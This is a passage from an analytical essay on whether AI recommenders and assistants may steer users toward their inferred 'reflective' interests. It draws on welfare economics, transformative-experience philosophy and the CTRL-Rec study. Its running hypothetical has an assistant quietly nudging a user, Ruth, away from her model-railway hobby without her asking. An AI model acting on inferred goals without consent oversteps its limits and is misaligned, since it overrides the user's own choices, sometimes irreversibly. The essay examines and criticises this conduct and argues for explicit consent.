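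The same could be true of Ruth. She might know everything about what running does for her heart and how completely the railway absorbs her, and there might still be no fact about which life is better for her. But the argument still allows for mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made one, and an assistant could safely point this out.

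Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, defends the approach by questioning the claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis and that there is little evidence for them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* responds by proposing a version without an inner agent, based on structural rationality, usually understood as how well a person's attitudes fit together. This makes the approach more believable, but it doesn't settle which attitudes a person should change when they conflict. For example, a student could become consistent by valuing the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12 both times.

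Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), tries to do without true preferences altogether. He suggests that people often weigh up the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights vary with the situation. His method has two steps:

1. Set aside choices based on a misunderstanding of what the options lead to.
2. Call one option better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

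Suppose someone would accept anywhere from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is framed, and understands the options each time. Bernheim concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to that person, and doesn't narrow the range further.

If Ruth gave up the railway because she wrongly thought the society had closed, the first step would rule out that choice. If she understood everything but picked trains when asked in the attic and running when asked after a run, the method would give no answer, and a company following it would leave her hobby alone. The drawback is that it may give no answer in many of the cases where a company most wants one.

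Bernheim also gives people's choices priority over their reports of well-being. He uses these reports mainly to predict what people would choose if they were properly informed. On his approach, Ruth's gladness a year later is evidence of what she would choose if properly informed, but it isn't conclusive.

### Biases in calm reflection

Even a choice made well in advance can depend on a passing state. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack when they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than when they chose after lunch. Their hunger when choosing affected what they ordered, even though the delay should have given their reflective selves control.

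Guilt can bias reflection in the opposite direction. Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, argue that people also suffer from too much self-control, and that they notice it only later. In one of their studies, 124 students read about one person who had eaten chocolate cake and another who had eaten fruit salad, either a day, a year or five years earlier, and judged which of them felt more regret. Other studies asked people about their own lives. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009), college students thought they had relaxed too much during a recent winter break but had studied and worked too much during the break a year earlier.

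Kivetz and Keinan argue that the reversal happens because guilt about an indulgence fades, while the sense of having missed out persists or grows. They report that the difference between regretting actions and regretting inaction doesn't explain it. Ruth might therefore call her late night in the attic a mistake if surveyed the next morning, but one of her best evenings if surveyed years later.

The time frame of a question can also change what people do next. *Remedying Hyperopia* (Keinan and Kivetz) reports two field experiments, at a shopping mall and around Thanksgiving, in which thinking about long-term regret led shoppers to buy more pleasurable things and spend more. A shop that asked customers how they would feel in ten years could sincerely say it was appealing to their reflective selves.

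A bias toward respectable activities is harder to detect because it can affect every answer a person gives. Running sounds healthy and model trains attract jokes, so Ruth might come to believe that running is the better use of her time just because everyone approves of it. Asking her on different days and in different words, and acting only on consistent answers, would remove the effects of hunger, recent guilt and leading questions, but not a prejudice she has every day.

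### When the experience changes the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies experiences that change a person in two ways. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes her definitions of both. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they couldn't have learned without having it. It is personally transformative if it substantially changes their point of view, for instance by revising their core preferences. Having a child is a standard example of both.

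*Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) gives the example of a one-time chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it's the best thing ever. But becoming a vampire may be what makes people like being one. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that you would be glad afterwards, but it doesn't show that you have reason to want it now.

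Giving up a hobby is a milder change, but a year of small suggestions can still alter what someone cares about. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that Sunstein's standard gives no definite answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They think assessing welfare directly might decide such cases, but they acknowledge serious doubts about whether the different goods can be compared.

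A company could at least test whether people are more often glad about one option than the other. Suppose it coaxed 1,000 randomly chosen, willing hobbyists towards running and another 1,000 deeper into their hobbies. If 85% of each group were glad a year later, their gladness would be no reason to prefer running. If 85% of the running group were glad but only 40% of the hobby group, that would be some reason, though running might just be more likely to change people's preferences in its favour.

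Sugden doubts that people who have come round to a choice have settled on it. In one of Sunstein's cases, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing. Sugden supposes that shortly before the operation, Thomas reads a medical website that presents the same facts the opposite way, and now wishes he had refused. Similarly, Ruth may be glad when the assistant asks about her running but miserable when she walks past a model shop.

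Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives another reason for distrust. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because people adjust what they want to what they can have without noticing. Ruth has sold her trains, so it suits her to think she has outgrown them.

Elster's account suggests testing an endorsement by making the lost option available again. If a friend offered Ruth a finished railway and her enthusiasm returned at once, her contentment was probably sour grapes. If she turned it down without regret, her endorsement would deserve more trust. An assistant could run an easier version of this test by restoring her reminders about the railway society for a month.

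In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing such choices should decide as if on behalf of a group made up of their past, present and future selves. Each self scores each possible life, and the person weights each self's scores and adds them up. The scores below are invented. In each column, the last row shows the score given by the Ruth who would exist if she lived that life.

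| Who judges | Ruth keeps the railway | Ruth takes up running |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth five years ago | 9 | 2 |
| Ruth now | 6 | 4 |
| Ruth a year from now | 6 | 9 |

With equal weights, the railway wins with an average of 7 to running's 5. With weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, running wins by 6.8 to 6.3. Unlike a survey at the end of the year, this method also counts Ruth's judgment from when she loved trains. But the result depends on the weights, and on whether a 9 from a new convert to running means as much as a 9 from a quiet model builder. Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to set their own weights. If a company set them, it would in effect decide whether Ruth kept her railway.

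### Does serving the reflective self avoid paternalism?

Anwar and colleagues argue that their recommender, which favors enriching items over tempting ones, isn't really paternalistic. They say it uncovers desires that temptation has hidden, and that every recommender has to choose which of a user's two selves to serve. They suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and one that maximizes engagement. In their model, users would always choose their system, because it serves the goals of the self that makes the choice.

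Although a feed ranked by clicks isn't neutral, choosing which self to serve is still a judgment about what is good for someone. Most people would call it paternalism if the company made that judgment without asking. Sunstein uses the word even more broadly. He calls a GPS device paternalistic because its directions are presented as better than the driver's own judgment about how to get somewhere, and he embraces paternalism of that kind. Sugden replies that if every hired expert is paternalistic, the word loses any useful meaning.

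Whichever of them is right about the word, the driver typed in the destination, while Ruth never told the assistant that she wanted to give up her trains. A company that infers someone's goal from their behavior and then steers them toward it can't defend itself by pointing out that a GPS takes its users where they chose to go.

The prediction that users would always choose the enriching system is also less certain than it sounds. No real user has yet faced that choice. The prediction assumes that users will be reflective when they sign up, but the snack experiment suggests that even choices about next week vary with the time of day when people make them.

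Those who did choose it might not foresee how it works. A student who signed up for enriching videos hasn't clearly agreed to see dull ones meant to send him back to his books. Offering the choice is still the best part of the proposal, and it answers the charge of paternalism better than the theory of two selves does.

### Inferring, stating or steering

A company could infer people's considered interests from surveys and behavior, as Anwar and colleagues propose. It could instead ask users to state their goals in advance, or let them steer in plain language as they go.

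Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a recommender of the last kind. A user can type a request such as "I do not want to see political content after 8pm". The system then adds a term to the usual weighted sum of predictions:

score = usual score + w × predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request

Asking a large language model to judge every film for every request would be far too slow. Carroll and colleagues therefore had one model invent requests and another score how well sampled films matched them, which gave 220,000 examples. They used these to train smaller models that turn each request and each film into a list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results approximates the large model's judgment. The system can compute the films' lists in advance, so it only has to compute one new list for each new request. It can then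 search the whole catalog instead of reordering a shortlist.

They tested it on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes searching for films using only ordinary genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the filters plus written requests. The ratings in the table are on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
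| Easy to express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Felt in control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Share of films already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Share of films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and interest were not statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the requests didn't reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate drop. Participants also gave their ratings immediately and could see which version had the new feature. Nobody asked them a month later whether they had watched the films or were glad they had. The study is good evidence that people like being able to say what they want, but it doesn't show whether doing so serves their considered interests.

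Consent is clearest when people write the instruction themselves. If Ruth had told the assistant in January that she wanted to spend one evening a week with friends and keep the railway, it would have had permission to suggest the running club but not to wean her off trains. Consent to inferred interests is much weaker, because a user who accepts a page of terms can't know what the company will infer. The company could get clearer consent by telling Ruth what it has inferred and asking before it acts, for instance with "You often mention feeling lonely. Would you like suggestions for getting out more?"

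Leaving is easy in all three arrangements if there is a visible off switch, but switching a system off doesn't undo what it has done. Ruth can delete the assistant in a minute, but rebuilding her railway would take years. This is a reason to require more explicit consent for changes that are hard to reverse. As with limits on screen time, a short delay before Ruth can cancel a stated goal is a reasonable way to keep her from dropping it on impulse without locking her into it.

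It is hard to infer what users want from their behavior when they behave alike for different reasons. One woman may stay in her attic because she loves it, and another because she dreads company. A system can use written goals and requests to tell them apart, but this favors people who know what they want and can put it into words. People can also mean different things by the same words, so two users who both ask for "respectful" political posts may disagree about almost every post.

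When a company wrongly infers what a user wants, the user suffers the consequences and may never find out. Ruth doesn't know what her year would have been like with the trains. People who state their own goals also suffer the consequences of their mistakes, but they can see what they asked for. With plain-language steering, a bad request produces bad recommendations within seconds, and the user can correct it. Steering does little to protect users from temptation, though, because someone who wants to be in bed by eleven can still type a request for more pranks at midnight.

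A company that gives users control also has to choose a default for those who don't use it. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely use existing controls, such as buttons for seeing less of something, and that these controls often don't work. The company should bear more of the responsibility when its default turns out badly for these users. Under a cautious default, the system would act on inferred interests when a user is plainly making a mistake, such as paying too much for identical electricity, but would ask Ruth before doing anything about her trains.
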